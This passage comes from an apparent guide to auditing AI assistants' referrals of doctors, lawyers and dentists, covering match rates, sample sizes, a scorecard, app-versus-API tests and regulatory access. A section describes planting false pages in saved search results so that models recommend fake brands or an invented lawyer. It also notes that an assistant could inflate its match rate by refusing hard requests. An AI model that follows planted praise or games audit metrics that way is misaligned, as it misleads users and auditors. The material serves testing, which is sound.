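An auditor who knows only that the software misses a quarter of the names overall can't detect this. The auditor has to measure the error rate separately for each group in the comparison.

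In the same audit, venues with opening hours on file had about half the odds of being recommended (odds ratio 0.54), and the result passed the usual statistical tests. Norly traced this error to 70 venues it had added to the census because an assistant had named them. The lookup that added them had not requested opening hours, so missing hours partly indicated that an assistant had already recommended the venue.

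Ibrahim and Zaki checked matches by hand and found their cross-state city matches. They also found that accepting partial names produced mostly false matches for advisory firms and nursing homes. Both errors would have inflated the match rates, and they fixed them before computing any results.

Their test for chance matches works only where the registry records specialties. Where it doesn't, the auditor could randomly assign each name to a different city and rerun the match. If about as many names match in the wrong cities as in the right ones, the original matches were probably coincidences.

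A recommendation can be correctly matched to a real business and still be bad. Norly checked whether the recommended venues were still open and found that some had closed. An audit that checked only whether each venue was real would have counted most of the closed ones as successes. Ravikumar recommends validating the matching rule in every audit of this kind, and the Bali results are a good reason to do so before looking at any other finding.

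### How many names are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new version of an assistant has raised its match rate from 64% to 70%. By convention, the audit should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its *power*) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of names needed from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.64 × 0.36 + 0.70 × 0.30] / (0.70 − 0.64)² ≈ 960.

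The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. Detecting a rise to only 67% would take about 3,900 names from each version.

These figures assume that the names are independent, but names from one city tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction multiplies *n* by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of names per city and ρ measures how alike the results within a city are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 15 names per city and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.4, so the auditor needs about 2,300 names from 154 cities.

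When the budget is limited, adding cities is usually better than asking more questions in each one. With only 100 cities and the same ρ, the auditor would need 216 names from each city, or 21,600 in total. Asking both versions the same questions in the same cities also helps, because some of the differences between cities then cancel out.

In Ibrahim and Zaki's data, the open-weight model's hospital gap between large and small metros was 19 points. Treating every name as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 points either way. When they resampled whole metros to account for clustering, the margin was 8 points, as if they had collected only a sixteenth as many names. With that margin, a 5-point gap could not have been distinguished from zero.

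The prompts cost little. At Ibrahim and Zaki's prices ($20 for about 2,000 prompts without search and $163 with it), collecting 2,300 names at three per answer would cost about $8 without search or $62 with it for each version. Staff time will probably cost more, especially where a registry has no downloadable file. Looking up 1,000 names by hand takes 33 hours at two minutes each.

### Testing for manipulation safely

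An auditor can find out whether false pages fool an assistant without putting any online. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, saved ten real search results for each of 225 product questions. In their own copies of some pages, they replaced a real brand with one that doesn't exist, then gave the pages to 12 models. No shopper could come across the fake brands. Their measure is

fooled rate = answers that recommend the fake brand / (number of models × number of products).

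The researchers also checked that the edited pages caused the models to name fake brands. The models named a fake brand in 5 of 1,680 answers when given no pages, and in none of 275 answers when given the unedited pages. Nearly all the answers counted as fooled recommended the brand rather than warning against it.

For referrals, the auditor could invent a lawyer, confirm that no register lists anyone by that name, and add praise for the lawyer to saved pages. An assistant that looks up every name should never recommend this lawyer, so the test shows whether the assistant checks the register but reveals little about its judgment. To test judgment, the auditor also needs a simulated register that lists some invented lawyers as licensed, so that the assistant has to recognize the false praise.

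Many assistants search several times to answer one question. *SafeSearch* (2025) therefore adds an unreliable page to the results of the first search only, so the assistant has a chance to find better evidence in later searches.

These tests measure what a model does with a false page, but not how often it would retrieve one. Auditors also can't run them on a consumer app unless the developer lets them control what the app retrieves. Thomas Germain tested the whole process with his hot-dog page, but on a harmless topic that almost nobody searches for. A live page about a fake immigration lawyer could lead someone to lose their case, and Luo and Chen warn that the harm may be irreversible once search engines have indexed the page.

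### A scorecard

The results could go on a six-line scorecard. The example figures are invented and describe an audit of 400 requests for a dentist, in which 360 answers gave three names each.

| Line | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | Names matched in the right place / all names given | 972 / 1,080 = 90% |
| Active-license rate | Matched names with a license active on the audit date / matched names | 953 / 972 = 98% |
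| Disciplinary ratio | Share of matched names with a disciplinary record / share expected among similar providers | 2% / 4% = 0.5 |
| Excess concentration | Gini coefficient of the recommendations − Gini coefficient of a random draw of the same size | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Planted-page success | Share of test answers naming the promoted provider with the planted page − share without it | 12% − 3% = 9 points |
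| Disclosure accuracy | Answers that describe the checks correctly and say what nobody checked / answers that name someone | 288 / 360 = 80% |

The scorecard should also give the share of requests that received names, here 360 of 400, or 90%. Otherwise an assistant could improve its match rate by refusing all the difficult requests.

The expected disciplinary rate has to account for the size of the firms the assistant recommends. Suppose 60% of its recommendations are large firms, 20% of which have a disciplinary record, and 40% are small firms, 2% of which do. The expected rate is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2%, or 12.8%. For individual dentists, years in practice may matter more than size, since a longer career leaves more time for a complaint.

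Subtracting the Gini coefficient of a random draw corrects for the size of the audit. The coefficient has to include every qualified provider, but in a small audit some will go unnamed by chance, which would make a fair assistant look biased without the correction. With 40 dentists and only 20 answers, a random draw has a Gini of about 0.4, compared with 0.06 for 1,000 answers.

Disclosure accuracy is the hardest item for an outsider to measure. An auditor can confirm that the State Bar lists a lawyer as active, but needs the developer's log to confirm that the assistant looked her up on December 3.

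Auditors should report each of the six lines separately, with its margin of error, because averaging them into one grade would let a high match rate hide a weakness to planted pages. They should also break down the results by profession, by search setting, and by large and small cities.

### Testing what users see

Most of the large audits, including Ibrahim and Zaki's and the one in Bali, used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model. Ordinary people use the consumer app, which adds its own instructions, search tools and memory.

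*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* compared the ChatGPT and Gemini apps with their APIs in September 2026, using 117 real shopping questions. The researchers asked each question in the app and sent it to the API less than a third of a second after capturing the app's answer. On average, the websites cited by the app and the API overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Much of this difference is ordinary variation, since repeating a question in the same app gave overlaps of 26.0% and 29.8%. The app and API may also have used different models, because the ChatGPT app did not show logged-out users which model it was using.

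The API and the chat apps perform differently even without web search. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, gave nine standard tests to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They turned off web search where they could and told Gemini not to use it. Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than answers in the apps. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Giving the API the apps' presumed hidden instructions, or changing its settings, did not reliably close the gap. Neither study tested referrals, so it is unclear how much the 64% match rate for doctors would change in the ChatGPT app.

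*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends testing the real chatbot when the auditor has the resources. An API copy is unlikely to be faithful if the auditor doesn't know the underlying model or its instructions, and even a good copy needs a small manual comparison with the original. But testing only the app is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that rate 2,000 questions would take 40 hours. A reasonable compromise is to ask the full set through the API and repeat about 100 questions in the app. If those produce 300 names, the margin of error on a 64% match rate is at least 5 points either way, which is still precise enough to reveal a serious discrepancy.

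Personalization makes the app even harder to test. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and chat history and used a fresh browser session for each trial. This makes their results easier to repeat but less like what a user would get from an assistant that remembers two years of conversations. To measure the effect of memory, an auditor could set up pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as a saved preference for a particular law firm, and request a lawyer from each account. Some pairs should be identical, because even identical accounts will get different lists. Only a difference larger than the one between identical accounts is evidence of personalization.

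### Repeating the audit

An audit describes how an assistant behaved on the day of the test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that developers often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after each release and run a smaller version regularly between releases. Gillani and Baig designed their experiment to be repeated, with a fixed set of invented doctors that anyone can show to a new model with one command.

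Match rates may improve after a release because the web or the registries changed, rather than the model. If the developer still offers the old version, the auditor should run both versions on the same day and check their answers against a fresh copy of the registry. Some of the questions should also stay secret, because a developer who can see all of them may fix the answers only for the cities and professions they cover.

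### Who can audit, and what they need

Universities, charities, journalists and professional regulators can all afford an audit of this size. Regulators are especially well placed to run one because they hold the disciplinary records. Companies that sell AI-visibility services have produced some of the largest audits, and they gain from showing that businesses need help. They should at least publish their analysis plans in advance, as Norly did.

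No outsider can observe everything that matters. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, ChatGPT's search returned an average of 37 pages per answer through the API, but the answer cited only about three. Someone who sees just the citations can't tell whether a missing dentist never turned up in the search or turned up and lost out. For a full audit, a developer would have to disclose:

- the model version, and whether it searched, for each answer;
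- every page the search returned, including those the answer didn't cite;
- the log of registry lookups, with dates and results;
- the list of qualified candidates and the method of choosing among them;
- any payments from providers, directories or booking services;
- how often the assistant named each provider to real users.

The last item matters most for concentration, because an auditor's questions can only approximate what millions of people ask. The developer could protect users by releasing these counts without any conversations and leaving out small counts. Since the counts could embarrass or promote named providers, giving them to approved researchers may be better than publishing them.

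European law may soon require some of this access. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), which gives it extra duties to meet by January 2027. These include independent audits and a public archive of ads, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study "systemic risks," and other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

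It is uncertain how much this will help with referrals. The risks the law covers include harm to public health, which could plausibly extend to invented doctors, but it is harder to argue that they include a few dentists getting most of the recommendations. The designation is also based on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it remains to be seen whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess chat anyway, as a system related to search. If regulators disagree, auditors could have the weakest rights over answers from memory, where Ibrahim and Zaki found the most invented names.
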